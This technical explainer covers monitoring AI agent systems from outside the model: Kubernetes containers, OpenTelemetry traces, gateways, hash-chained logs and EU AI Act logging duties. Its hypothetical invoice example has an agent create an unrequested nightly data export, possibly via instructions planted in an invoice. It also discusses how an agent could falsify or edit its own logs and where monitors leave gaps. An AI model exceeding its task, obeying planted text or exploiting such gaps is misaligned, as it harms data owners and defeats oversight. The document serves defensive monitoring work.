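# Monitoring AI Systems from Outside the Model: Containers, API Calls and the Limits of Interface Observation

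## Containers, API calls and the points from which an AI system can be observed

Monitoring an AI system from outside the model means recording what the software and machines around it do, without reading the model's internal numbers. The system usually runs in the cloud, where a language model answers requests, another program acts on its answers, and others hold the tools and data. These programs run in containers and send each other requests over a network. Each exchange leaves records in several places, and a company can collect many of them even when the model belongs to someone else.

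Engineers were monitoring machine learning systems before language models could act. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers on the subject and defines monitoring as the continuous observation of a system in production, through data that engineers collect and analyse. In the basic design it describes, a monitor captures a model's inputs and predictions and computes metrics from them, for instance to catch a drop in accuracy. A system that acts needs more than this. If a model's answer leads a program to delete a file or send data to another company, an operator would want a record of that action as well as the prediction.

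### Containers, pods and nodes

A container is a process, or a group of processes, that the operating system isolates from others while they all share one kernel. The kernel, the core of the operating system, allocates memory and processor time. A program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Containers start from images, as *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains. An image holds the executables and libraries that one application needs, and the host's kernel supplies the rest. Developers often split an application into many containerized components, each with a single function.

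Linux isolates containers mainly through namespaces and control groups. Namespaces limit what a process can see. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including those for process IDs, mount points, network devices and ports, user IDs and the hostname. A process in a container with its own process-ID namespace sees only that container's processes, although the kernel still tracks every process on the machine. Control groups let the kernel limit the processor time, memory and number of processes that each group of processes can use. Linux man-pages' *CGROUPS(7)* also describes how they account for resource use. This accounting is more useful for monitoring than the limits are, because it gives an operator usage figures for each container that don't come from the program inside.

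One kernel usually serves all the containers on a machine, so a recorder in that kernel covers all of them, whatever programming language their developers used. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends stronger isolation for containers that run model-written code, because a single flaw in a shared kernel is enough to let a program break out. One option, gVisor, places a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. Another, Kata Containers, gives each pod a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Both make monitoring from the host's kernel harder, because it no longer receives the container's system calls directly.

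Kubernetes is an open-source system for running containers across many machines. Its smallest deployable unit is the pod, which consists of one or more containers that share a network address. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, containers in the same pod can reach each other through localhost, the address by which a machine refers to itself, while containers in different pods use ordinary IP networking. A recorder on the network between pods therefore does not capture traffic between containers in the same pod.

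Pods run on nodes, which are physical or virtual machines, and a control plane manages the nodes. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes the parts of the control plane: an API server through which people and programs make changes, a store for the cluster's data, a scheduler that picks a node for each new pod, and controllers that respond to events, for example by starting a pod when too few are running. On every node, a program called the kubelet makes sure the containers are running. Companies that buy a managed Kubernetes service often have the cloud provider run the control plane.

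Containers are also disposable. Chandramouli and colleagues note that operators normally replace a running container instead of changing it, and they advise storing data elsewhere. A log kept only inside a container is lost when the container is destroyed, unless a collector has already copied it out.

An API call is a structured request from one program to another, most often over HTTP. The request names an address and an operation and may carry data. The receiving program returns a status code and usually a response. Status 200 means only that the exchange succeeded. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that cloud engineers treat a service that returns 200 as healthy, but that the code is no evidence that an AI agent's result is correct. The TLS protocol encrypts most API traffic between two endpoints, so a machine along the route can log that a call took place and roughly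 how large it was, but not what it contained.

### The parts of an AI deployment

A trained model is stored as a set of numbers called weights. An inference server has to load the weights, run the computation for each incoming request and return the output. The agent program is the software around the model that sends it prompts, runs the tool calls it outputs and returns the results to it. Tool servers are separate services that give the agent program access to resources such as a database, a search engine or a code repository. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024.

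A language model cannot query a database itself. It produces text, some of which takes the form of a tool call, a structured request for the agent program to run a function, command or query. The agent program carries out the request and sends the result back to the model, which produces the next step. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as any software that reaches a language model, turns its output into actions in a loop, and has tools that act on its surroundings. A script of a few dozen lines meets this definition. Monitoring from outside the model is possible because ordinary programs carry out these actions and leave their usual records.

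How much of an agent's tool use can be observed from outside depends on where developers put the tools. An MCP tool server can run in another pod, where calls to it cross the network. It can also run as a subprocess of the agent program and exchange messages with it over standard input and output, without using the network. Developers can also do without a server, as Bandara, Gore and colleagues did in a workflow that turns news into podcasts, described in *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (2025). Their agent kept failing unpredictably when it used an MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, so they replaced the server with a function that the agent calls directly. They report that this made the workflow more reliable and easier to audit. It also removed a boundary at which a separate component could log the tool call.

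Developers deploy agent systems much like other services. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026), which assesses 433 open-source agent deployments, describes the standard process, in which developers package the system as a container image and a platform such as Docker or Kubernetes runs it.

The parts of an AI system that an operator holds depend on how it gets its model. A company that rents a model through a provider's API holds the agent program, its own tool servers and data, the prompts it sent and the responses it received. The provider holds the weights and the inference server. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats such a company as its typical "grey-box" investigator, who has logs, system prompts and tool traces but no weights or training data.

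A company that hosts its own model controls all of these parts and can also record activity at the inference server. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) describes a test deployment of this kind, in which the inference server vLLM ran on Kubernetes behind a gateway. The monitoring covered processor and memory use, vLLM's own metrics, application logs, network telemetry and kernel traces. Collecting the kernel traces required no changes to the application's code. None of this monitoring examined the model's internals, although someone who has the weights could do that too.

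Some arrangements fall in between. Canale and Soulis list cloud platforms that resell a provider's models, aggregators that offer hundreds of models behind one API, and inference platforms that host models with openly available weights. A customer of an inference platform can download the weights it pays to use and still have no access to the server that processes its requests.

### An invoice query, hop by hop

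Suppose a company runs an assistant for its finance staff on Kubernetes. The agent program runs in pod A, a tool server in pod B and the invoice database in pod C. The company rents the model but runs its own gateway, a service that logs and checks API calls, then forwards or refuses them. Pod A calls both the model and pod B through the gateway. The gateway ends each encrypted connection and opens a new one, so it can log the content of the calls. An employee asks the assistant which invoices are overdue.

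1. The agent program receives the question, adds its standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends everything to the model's API.
2. The model returns a tool call: search the invoices for those with the status "overdue". Nothing has touched the data yet.
3. The agent program sends this call to the tool server in pod B as an MCP message.
4. The tool server turns the message into a database query and sends it to pod C. The database returns 41 rows.
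5. The rows go back to pod A, and the agent program includes them in a second model call. Customer names and amounts now leave the cluster for the model provider.
6. The model returns a written answer and one more tool call, which asks the agent program to run a command. The agent program shows the employee the answer and starts a command-line client as a child process in pod A.
7. The client asks the cluster's API server to create a CronJob, the Kubernetes object for recurring tasks, with the schedule "@daily".
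8. At midnight the control plane creates a new pod, pod D, which queries the database and copies the list of overdue invoices to a storage service at the cloud provider. The same happens every night from then on.

The employee never asked for a nightly export. The agent may have harmlessly read too much into the question, or it may have followed a sentence planted in an invoice's comment field. Podala Narasimha warns that text an agent only reads, such as a log line or a ticket, can redirect what it does, and that the agent then acts with its own permissions. The example assumes that those permissions include creating CronJobs. Podala Narasimha advises against such a set-up and proposes read-only access by default, with no network route from the agent's pod to the API server. Under that design, step 7 would fail or have to go through a tool server behind the gateway.

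Step 8 is hard to monitor because no model takes part in it. The conversation ended hours earlier, and pod D runs like any other scheduled task. Kubernetes' *CronJob* explains that each night's pod is named partly after the CronJob, so an investigator can use the pod's name to find the schedule but not the conversation behind it. By default the cluster also keeps only the last three successful jobs, so an operator who lists the finished jobs after a week of successful exports will find only three of the seven nights.

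### Six observation points

An observation point is a place in the deployment where someone can record activity. The table gives six for the invoice example.

| Observation point | What an operator can record there | What the record lacks | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Prompts, model responses, tool calls and results (steps 1–6) | Anything the developers did not instrument, such as the client's own request in step 7 | The developers; the agent program and tool server write their own logs |
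| Gateway | Content, time, caller and status of both model calls and of the call to pod B | The database query, the request to the API server, activity inside a pod | The operator's platform or security team |
| Kernel of each node | Processes started, files opened and connections made by every container on the node, including the client and pod D | The reason for an action; encrypted content, unless a tool captures it before encryption | Whoever administers the nodes, usually the operator |
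| Control plane | The request to create the CronJob and the account that made it; the creation of pod D each night | Model calls; what programs do inside their pods | The operator, or the cloud provider in a managed service |
| Network | Addresses, times and sizes of connections between pods and to outside services | Content under TLS, the process behind a connection, traffic inside a pod | The operator within the cluster, the cloud provider beneath it |
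| Cloud provider | Each night's write to the storage service and the identity used; resource use of the virtual machines | Prompts, tool calls and most activity inside containers | The cloud provider; the customer reads the logs on offer |

The property in the last column affects how far an operator can trust a record. A self-reported record is a log or trace written by the software whose behaviour it describes. An independent record comes from a component that the observed workload does not run or control. The application's logs are self-reported, while the other five points can supply independent records as long as the agent has no administrative rights over them.

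Application logs are nonetheless the richest source, and the only one in the table that describes events in the agent's own terms. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), five agents record their model and tool calls through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such traces. Each agent writes a separate log, so anyone following a request from one agent to the next has to join the logs. A larger gap, according to *Agent-Warden* (2026), is that these traces contain only what participating components expose, and may omit the work of generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes. The command-line client in step 6 is one such child process. Its start and its network connection would still show up at the kernel, where operators can record events with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small verified programs inside the kernel.

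Podala Narasimha draws the line of trust in roughly the same place, treating the control plane, the node's kernel and the gateway as trusted, and the model, the agent process and everything the agent has read as untrusted. The paper reports no measurements, so this is a design assumption. An attacker who took over a node's kernel would break that assumption, and the kernel's records would no longer be independent.

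Each row of the table covers only part of what happened. In the example, the gateway's log contains a model response that asks for a command, and the control plane's log contains a new CronJob a second later, but neither log shows that the response led to the job. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe this as a gap between an agent's stated intent, which appears in its prompts and responses, and its low-level actions, which appear in system calls. They argue that existing tools capture one or the other and cannot correlate the two.

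### What counts as outside the model

A record comes from outside the model if capturing it required only the model's inputs and outputs, or the activity of the software and machines around the model. Records that required access to the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output) or the gradients (the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights) come from inside. The distinction doesn't depend on who owns the model. A company that hosts its own model but logs only prompts and response times is observing it from outside, while customers could observe a provider's model from inside if its API returned activations.

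The terms in the audit literature do not match this distinction exactly. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, grey-box access means having the deployment's logs and prompts but not the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "grey-box" for limited access to the model's inner workings, including activations, and has a separate category, "outside-the-box", for additional information about how a system was developed and deployed. The invoice company's tool-call logs are grey-box evidence under the first definition but probably not under the second.

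Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some APIs return this reasoning text. It falls outside the model, although it can read like a view of the inside, because the model generates it token by token (a token is a word or part of one) in the same way as the answer, and a gateway can log it like any other output. The provider may return the text in full, shorten it or withhold it, and the customer cannot always tell which. Suppose the text before step 6 contained the sentence "finance will want this list every night". The company would then know that the response included that sentence before the tool call, but it would not have observed the computation that produced the call.

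Token probabilities are harder to classify. At each step a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the inference server picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Some APIs return the probability of the chosen token and of a few alternatives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* puts sampling probabilities in the grey-box category, next to activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to the logarithms of these probabilities (log-probabilities) as distinct from both black-box access and access to the weights. The distinction is useful because token probabilities carry information that is missing from the text. For example, if the first token of the tool call in step 6 had a probability of 0.55 and a token ending the response had 0.44, the export almost did not happen, but the text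 would not show this.

Token probabilities count as observations from outside the model because they are the network's output, and reading them requires no access to weights, activations or gradients. The server uses them to select the visible token. A customer who rents a model still depends on the provider to return the probabilities and report them truthfully, and any monitor built on them will stop working if the provider removes them from its API.

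## Records the application writes about itself, and how far they can be trusted

The records an application writes about itself are mostly traces. A trace records one request as it passes through several services, and a span is one timed operation within it, such as a model call or a database query.

### How a trace follows a request between containers

Tracing depends on an identifier that the programs handling a request pass along to each other. In the invoice example it works as follows:

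1. The employee's question reaches the agent program in pod A. A tracing library in that program generates a random trace ID and opens the first span, called the root, which has an ID of its own.
2. For every operation that follows, the library opens another span. It stores the trace ID, a new span ID and the ID of the parent, meaning the span that was open when the operation began.
3. When the agent program calls the tool server, the library adds the trace ID and the current span's ID to the request's headers.
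4. The library in pod B reads the header and opens a span under the same trace ID, with the caller's span as its parent.
5. Each program sends its finished spans to a collector, which forwards them to a database. The database groups the spans by trace ID and rebuilds the tree from the parent IDs.

The usual format for the header is Trace Context, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A request from pod A might carry this line:

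`traceparent: 00-6e1f0b7a92c44d35a8e07b1c5d2f9e60-c47a19e2b05d8f36-01`

The leading 00 is the format version. The next 32 hexadecimal digits are the trace ID, and the 16 after that are the ID of the calling span. The final 01 is a flag the caller sets when it is recording the trace.

A tool server that runs as a subprocess and communicates over standard input and output receives no HTTP headers, but MCP messages can carry the same value in a metadata field. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the draft conventions for MCP cover this, but that not every MCP implementation follows them yet.

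The trace header is unsigned, so the receiving program cannot check whether the value the calling program filled in is right. If a program along the way drops the header, the next library starts a new trace, and the database then shows one request as two unrelated ones without reporting an error.

### The span tree of the invoice query

OpenTelemetry publishes agreed names for spans and their attributes, which it calls semantic conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and tool calls, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a span for the agent's run as a whole. With invented values, a fully instrumented version of the invoice query would produce this tree:

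```
invoke_agent finance-assistant                    pod A
  gen_ai.operation.name        invoke_agent
  gen_ai.conversation.id       conv_2207
|
+- chat example-model                             pod A, steps 1-2
|    gen_ai.operation.name       chat
|    gen_ai.request.model        example-model
|    gen_ai.response.model       example-model-2026-08-14
|    gen_ai.usage.input_tokens   1310
|    gen_ai.usage.output_tokens  38
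|
+- execute_tool search_invoices                   pod A, steps 3-4
|  |  gen_ai.operation.name      execute_tool
|  |  gen_ai.tool.name           search_invoices
|  |  gen_ai.tool.call.id        call_01
|  |
|  +- tools/call search_invoices                  pod A, MCP client
|     |  mcp.method.name         tools/call
|     |
|     +- tools/call search_invoices               pod B, MCP server
|        |
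|        +- SELECT invoices                       pod B, database query
|
+- chat example-model                             pod A, steps 5-6
|    gen_ai.operation.name       chat
|    gen_ai.request.model        example-model
|    gen_ai.response.model       example-model-2026-08-14
|    gen_ai.usage.input_tokens   4620
|    gen_ai.usage.output_tokens  195
|
+- execute_tool run_command                       pod A, step 6
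     gen_ai.operation.name       execute_tool
     gen_ai.tool.name            run_command
     gen_ai.tool.call.id         call_02
```

The tree contains no text from the conversation, but an engineer could still infer from its numbers that the agent program sent the query's results to the model provider. Input to the model rose from 1,310 tokens in the first call to 4,620 in the second. Subtracting the first call's 38 output tokens from the increase leaves 3,272 tokens, or about 80 for each of the 41 rows.

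Some attributes are weaker evidence than their names suggest. The requested model is the name the agent program sent, and the returned model is the name in the provider's response, often a dated version of the requested one. Neither proves which model ran. The conventions also include a provider field, which the instrumentation fills in from the information available to it. OpenTelemetry warns that this field can be wrong because many companies offer their models through an OpenAI-compatible interface, and a library may label them all "openai".

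### What the conventions record only on request

Each attribute has a requirement level. For a model call, the operation and the provider are required, and the token counts are recommended. The content is "opt-in", so instrumentation should leave it out unless someone switches it on. This content includes the system instructions, the messages sent to the model, the messages it returned, its tool definitions, and the arguments and results of each tool call.

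For the invoice company, the default trace leaves out the most important detail, the command that created a nightly export. The last span shows that the agent program ran a tool called run_command at a certain time, but the trace doesn't include the tool call's arguments, which contain the command. It also doesn't include the model response that asked for the command. An investigator would have the identifier call_02 on the tool span and nothing on the model-call span to match it with.

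OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content. Developers can leave it out, which is the default. They can record it on the spans, which suits test environments where the volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it. They can also store it in a separate system and put only a reference on the span, which the conventions recommend for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. A separate store can have its own access rules, and the code that uploads to it should run even for requests whose spans the tracing system discards. When OpenTelemetry published this advice, it had not yet settled on a common way to write the references.

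The names are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists their status as "Development". The project has since replaced those pages with a notice, *Moved*, that points to a separate repository. Wang, writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and found that on 21 August 2026 the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. The rest of the project is much more settled. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts OpenTelemetry, declared it ready for widespread production use in May 2026 (*Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation*, 2026).

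Changes to OpenTelemetry's AI conventions can cause monitoring to fail without an error message. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including the replacement of the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Libraries written for version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep emitting the old names until an operator opts in to the new ones, so two containers in one deployment can record the same fact under different names. A query for the new name then misses every span from the container that still uses the old one. Datadog (2026) reports a partial remedy, a component for OpenTelemetry's collector that translates the attributes of two other tracing schemes, OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, into the official ones.

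Coverage is also uneven, because someone has to write instrumentation for each agent framework and update it whenever the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial work and reports a test in which AI agents did much of it while engineers reviewed the plan and the code.

### Where the tree breaks

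The tree ends at run_command, although the invoice example has two more steps.

The command-line client that creates the CronJob in step 7 has no tracing library, so it opens no span and adds no header to its request. The agent program could pass the trace ID to the client in an environment variable, a named value that a process inherits when it starts, but the client would also have to read the ID and use it. In 2026, OpenTelemetry was asking for help to stabilize a format for passing trace IDs this way. An outside tool can fill part of the gap. OpenTelemetry (2026) announced the first stable version of an eBPF-based recorder that captures traces from running Linux programs without changes to their source code.

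Step 8 is not connected to the trace. Trace IDs are passed along with requests, and the request ended long before midnight. When the control plane starts pod D, any tracing library in pod D generates a new trace ID and a new root span. A week of exports would therefore produce at most seven separate traces, none of them connected to the employee's question. A developer could have arranged for the original trace ID to be written into the CronJob as a label for pod D to read, but only before the agent created the job. Otherwise, linking the nightly pods to the conversation requires records from other observation points, as the section on linking outputs to actions explains.

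### Independence, integrity and completeness

Operators often ask whether they can trust a log. The question is easier to answer for three separate properties:

- **Independence** concerns who wrote the record, and separates independent records from self-reported ones.
- **Integrity** concerns what happened to the record afterwards. A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was written.
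- **Completeness** concerns what is missing. A set of records is complete if it contains an entry for every event of the type it is meant to cover.

A log can have any of these properties without the others. The gateway's log in the invoice example is independent and may be unaltered, but it omits the request in step 7, which did not pass through the gateway. The agent program's own log could contain every tool call and still be worthless as evidence if the agent can edit the file.

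The application writes the spans in the tree itself, so they are not independent evidence of what it did, though they may still be accurate. Most errors in such records are probably ordinary bugs, such as a program logging a tool call as successful before the tool has finished. But a program that an attacker has taken over can write anything in its records, and so can an agent whose commands run with access to the agent program's files. The section on alerts describes a case from July 2026 that involved falsified tool-call records.

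When these records are incomplete, the cause is usually mundane. Storing every trace is expensive, so many teams sample, keeping only a share of them. A team that keeps a random tenth of its traces has a 90% chance of holding no trace of the conversation in which the agent created the CronJob. Sampling works well for performance work, where one slow request resembles the next, but poorly for finding a single unusual action. Maintenance also causes losses. Datadog explains that, as of May 2026, any change to the configuration of OpenTelemetry's collector restarted all of its components, and that a component deciding which traces to keep lost the data it held in memory.

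### Hash-chained logs and storage off the host

Integrity is the property that cryptography can help with. A hash function H takes an input of any length and returns a short value of fixed length. The same input always gives the same value, and for a secure function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. A hash-chained log stores such a value with every entry, computed from the entry and the value before it:

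`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || m_i)`

Here m_i is the text of entry number i, h_i is its hash, and || means that the two pieces are joined end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h_0. Suppose the agent program logs three events, with the hashes shortened to four invented characters and h_0 set to 0000:

| i | Entry m_i | Computation | h_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:11 search_invoices, status overdue | H(0000 \|\| m_1) | 7c1e |
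| 2 | 14:02:15 run_command, create CronJob | H(7c1e \|\| m_2) | 51c8 |
| 3 | 14:02:16 run ended | H(51c8 \|\| m_3) | e09b |

Suppose an intruder later changes entry 2 to "run_command, list files". An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 9d40 for the second hash, but the log has 51c8. The intruder could replace the stored hash with 9d40, but then the third hash would no longer match, because H(9d40 || m_3) gives 36fa and the log has e09b. To hide a change to one entry, the intruder must therefore recompute that entry's hash and every hash after it.

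An intruder who can write to the file and knows the formula can change an entry and recompute the hashes from there to the end of the chain, and the log will still pass the check. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the two remaining entries still form a valid chain. The chain protects the log only if a copy of its latest hash is kept where the intruder can't reach it. An auditor who has the hash e09b from an earlier copy will notice either change.

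For this reason, operators send the hashes, and preferably the entries themselves, to append-only storage on another machine. The workload's account there can add entries but cannot change or delete them, and the storage service blocks deletions by anyone else until a set period has passed. An intruder can still rewrite entries made since the last hash was sent, so if the agent program sends the latest hash once a minute, up to a minute of entries is unprotected. The storage also needs a different administrator from the workload's, because an agent with permission to manage the company's cloud account could otherwise change the storage rules.

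Even a perfectly protected chain cannot show whether an entry was true when the program wrote it, because the formula takes only the entries and the previous hashes as inputs. If the agent program runs the command that creates the CronJob but logs it as "list files", the text and hash are the same as if it really had listed files. No check of the chain can distinguish the two cases, and sending the entry to append-only storage would only preserve the false version.

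The same holds for events that the program never logged. If it writes nothing about run_command, the log goes straight from the invoice search to the end of the run, and the two entries form an intact chain. Numbering the entries does not solve this, because the program numbers only the events it records. A gap in the numbers shows that an entry disappeared after the program numbered it.

The only way to test for missing events is to compare the log with a record from elsewhere, such as the model provider's usage report. The two model calls in the invoice trace used 6,163 tokens in total. If the provider's report shows 9,000 tokens for the same credentials and period, the calls that used the other 2,837 tokens have no span. This test would miss the client's request in step 7, which used no tokens, so the company would have to check for that request by comparing its traces with the kernel's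 or the control plane's records. Even when two records agree, both may be missing an event that neither could have captured.

### What it costs to keep prompts

To record the command in step 6, a company has to turn on content recording, which collects much more than commands. OpenTelemetry describes prompts and responses as often large and likely to contain personal data. It lists storage costs, regulation and differing access rights as reasons not to capture them by default.

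In the invoice example, the 41 rows appear in the trace as the result of the tool call and again as input to the second model call. Some of the names and amounts appear a third time in the written answer. The invoice database may be open only to finance staff, but engineers from every team can often search the tracing database, which gives them access to the customer data copied there.

Longer conversations make the duplication worse, because the conventions define a call's input as the whole chat history up to that point. If each of 20 model calls adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the conversation contains 20,000 tokens of distinct text, but the spans store 210,000 in total, because they record 1,000 for the first call, 2,000 for the second and so on up to 20,000 for the last.

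Passwords and access keys also end up in traces. Employees paste them into questions, agents read configuration files that may contain them, and commands sometimes include them as arguments. Anyone who can read a trace that contains a working key can use that key. The conventions allow developers to filter content before it leaves the program, but a filter that looks for known key formats will miss a password in an ordinary sentence. Filtering also removes evidence. If the filter cuts the arguments of run_command because they contain a key, it removes the record of the CronJob too.

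Deletion conflicts with append-only storage. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires, and in some circumstances people can demand that an organisation erase it. A chained log with prompts in its entries can't comply without breaking the chain. The usual way around this is to keep the prompt outside the chain and put only a hash of it in the entry:

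`c_i = H(s_i || x_i)`

In this formula, x_i is the prompt and s_i is a random value that the company stores next to it. When the retention period ends, the company deletes both. The entry with c_i remains and the chain still passes its check, but nobody can establish what the prompt contained. Without the random value, someone could guess a short prompt by hashing every name on a customer list and checking which result matched the entry.

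OpenTelemetry leaves the retention period to the operator. Wang advises companies to write a policy before they turn on content recording. The policy should say which environments may capture full content, what to filter out, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it. For a company like the one in the example, a reasonable policy might keep tool-call arguments for months, since they are short and show what the agent did. It might keep full prompts for only a few weeks, in a separate store. Once the prompts are deleted, the company could no longer check old tool calls against the text that led to them.

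### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring or assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and AI that serves as a safety component of products like medical devices. An assistant that lists overdue invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but it probably would if the company used it to assess whether individual customers were creditworthy.

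Three articles deal with logs:

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the deployer need for monitoring the system. For remote biometric identification the article lists specific contents, among them the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match.
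- **Article 19** obliges providers to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. The period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.
- **Article 26** obliges deployers to keep the logs under their control, for the same minimum period and with the same exception.

Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A company that builds a high-risk assistant for its own staff on a rented model can be both. The limit to logs "under their control" matters for such a company because it holds its agent program's traces but not the records on the model provider's inference server.

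None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as *The National Law Review* reported that month.

The articles do not specify how much of a conversation a company must record. Except for biometric identification, Article 12 describes the purposes of the logs but does not list the fields they must contain, so a trace without prompts could be enough for one system and too little for another. A company that deletes its traces after 30 days would have to keep the required events for longer or extract them into a separate log. None of the three articles requires logs to be written independently or protected against later changes, so a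 log that an agent wrote about itself, and could have edited, might meet all three.

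## What a gateway or proxy sees of API calls

A company that wants an independent record of its AI system's API calls, including their content, usually gets it from a gateway. A gateway is a kind of proxy, a program that receives requests meant for another service and passes them on. Most API calls are encrypted with TLS, so a proxy can read them only if it is one of the connection's two endpoints.

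### How a proxy reads encrypted calls

In TLS termination, the caller's TLS connection ends at the proxy, which decrypts the request and opens a second TLS connection to the destination. The response returns through the same two connections. The proxy briefly holds the request and the response as plain text, and can log, change or block either.

The setup is simplest when the caller addresses the proxy directly. The invoice company's developers give the agent program the gateway's address instead of the model provider's. The gateway presents a certificate for its own name, checks who is calling, adds the provider's API key and forwards the request.

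Some programs have the provider's address built in, and an intercepting proxy can read their calls too. Google Cloud's *TLS inspection overview* describes how its own product does this:

1. A client tries to open a TLS connection to an outside site, and the proxy intercepts the attempt.
2. The proxy generates a temporary certificate for that site, signed by a certificate authority that the company controls.
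3. The client checks the certificate. It accepts it only if an administrator has already installed the company's root certificate on the client's machine.
4. The client sends its request, which the proxy decrypts and checks against the company's rules.
5. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the real site, encrypts the request again and sends it on.

The order in which a proxy sets up its connections to the client and the server can vary. The open-source proxy mitmproxy connects to the real server before it finishes setting up the connection with the client, because it copies the names in the server's certificate into the one it presents to the client.

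Interception fails when a program's developers have pinned a certificate, meaning that the program accepts only one particular key or authority. The program then rejects the proxy's certificate and closes the connection. The operator can either leave the program broken or exempt its traffic from inspection. The proxy logs no content for exempted traffic, so the list of exemptions shows where the record has known gaps.

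### Three places for the proxy

**A central gateway** handles the model calls, and often the tool calls, of many pods. One example is agentgateway, an open-source proxy for model and MCP traffic. In the format that agentgateway's *Metrics and logs* describes, the second model call of the invoice query would produce roughly this entry, with invented values:

```
14:02:15 src.addr=10.0.3.17:51544 http.status=200
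  gen_ai.operation.name=chat
  gen_ai.request.model=example-model
  gen_ai.response.model=example-model-2026-08-14
  gen_ai.usage.input_tokens=4620
  gen_ai.usage.output_tokens=195  duration=2610ms
```

The default entry, like the default trace, leaves out the command that created the nightly export. An operator can add prompts, responses and tool calls to the entry, but agentgateway extracts tool calls only when configured to, partly because inspecting large responses slows it down. With that setting on, the entry would also contain call_02, the tool name run_command and the full command. The company would then have a record of the command the model requested, and the agent program could not have edited that record.

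An independent log can still contain fields supplied by the calling program. agentgateway's *View and customize access logs* shows a gateway copying a user ID from a request header. The calling program fills in that header, so the user ID is only as reliable as the caller. Session IDs have the same weakness. Envoy AI Gateway's *GenAI Distributed Tracing* suggests sending them in headers because calls may arrive without a trace to group them by.

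To identify the employee as well as the agent, the gateway needs a credential it can verify. Podala Narasimha proposes that the gateway exchange the employee's login token for a narrower one that names both. Without this, every request appears in the log under the same agent, whichever employee made it.

An operator who checks token counts against the provider's usage report also needs to know how the provider counts cached tokens, which are parts of an earlier prompt that it reuses. According to agentgateway, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock leave cached tokens out of the input count, while OpenAI and Google Gemini include them. If 1,310 of the 4,620 input tokens came from the cache, the reported input count would be 3,310 under the first method and 4,620 under the second. An operator who overlooked this could mistake the difference for missing tokens.

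**A sidecar proxy** runs as an extra container in each pod. Sidecars are the older form of service mesh, a set of centrally managed proxies that carry traffic between an application's services. Istio's *Sidecar or ambient?* compares the two designs that Istio, an open-source mesh, supports. When the application leaves encryption to the sidecar, the sidecar can read each HTTP request and record its method, path, status and duration. If the agent program encrypts its own calls, the sidecar can record only the connection.

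Istio's *Security Model* places a sidecar inside the same trust boundary as the application and advises operators to assume that anyone who takes over the application has also taken over the sidecar. This makes a sidecar's log weaker evidence than a gateway's.

**A node-level mesh** moves the proxy out of the pod. In Istio's version, one proxy on each node handles connections for all the pods there and records addresses, ports and bytes sent and received. Istio's *Overview* explains that this proxy doesn't terminate the application's HTTP traffic or read its headers. A second, optional proxy called a waypoint inspects individual requests. It serves a group of workloads and runs in its own pod. An operator can record connections everywhere and add waypoints only where closer inspection is useful, for example in front of the tool server.

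A compromised application cannot control the node proxy or the waypoint. But a waypoint serves many workloads, and according to Istio, anyone who compromises a waypoint can read, change or drop all the traffic it receives. The same applies to a central gateway, which also stores the provider's API key.

The table applies the three designs to the invoice example.

| | Central gateway | Sidecar in pod A | Node proxy, no waypoint |
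|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | The agent program's credential; the employee only if the program passes on a token | Pod A's service account | Pod A's service account |
| Prompt and response | Full text, if switched on | None by default | None |
| Tokens | Counts for both model calls | None, unless it can parse the model's API | None; bytes only |
| Tool arguments | In the model's response and the MCP message, if switched on | None by default | None |
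| Refusals | Its own, with reasons, and the provider's | Its own, and status codes from others if it can read them | Connections it refused |
| Errors | Status codes, and errors inside MCP messages | Status codes, if it can read the request | Failed connections |
| Step 7 (creating the CronJob) | Nothing | A connection to the API server, if captured | The same |
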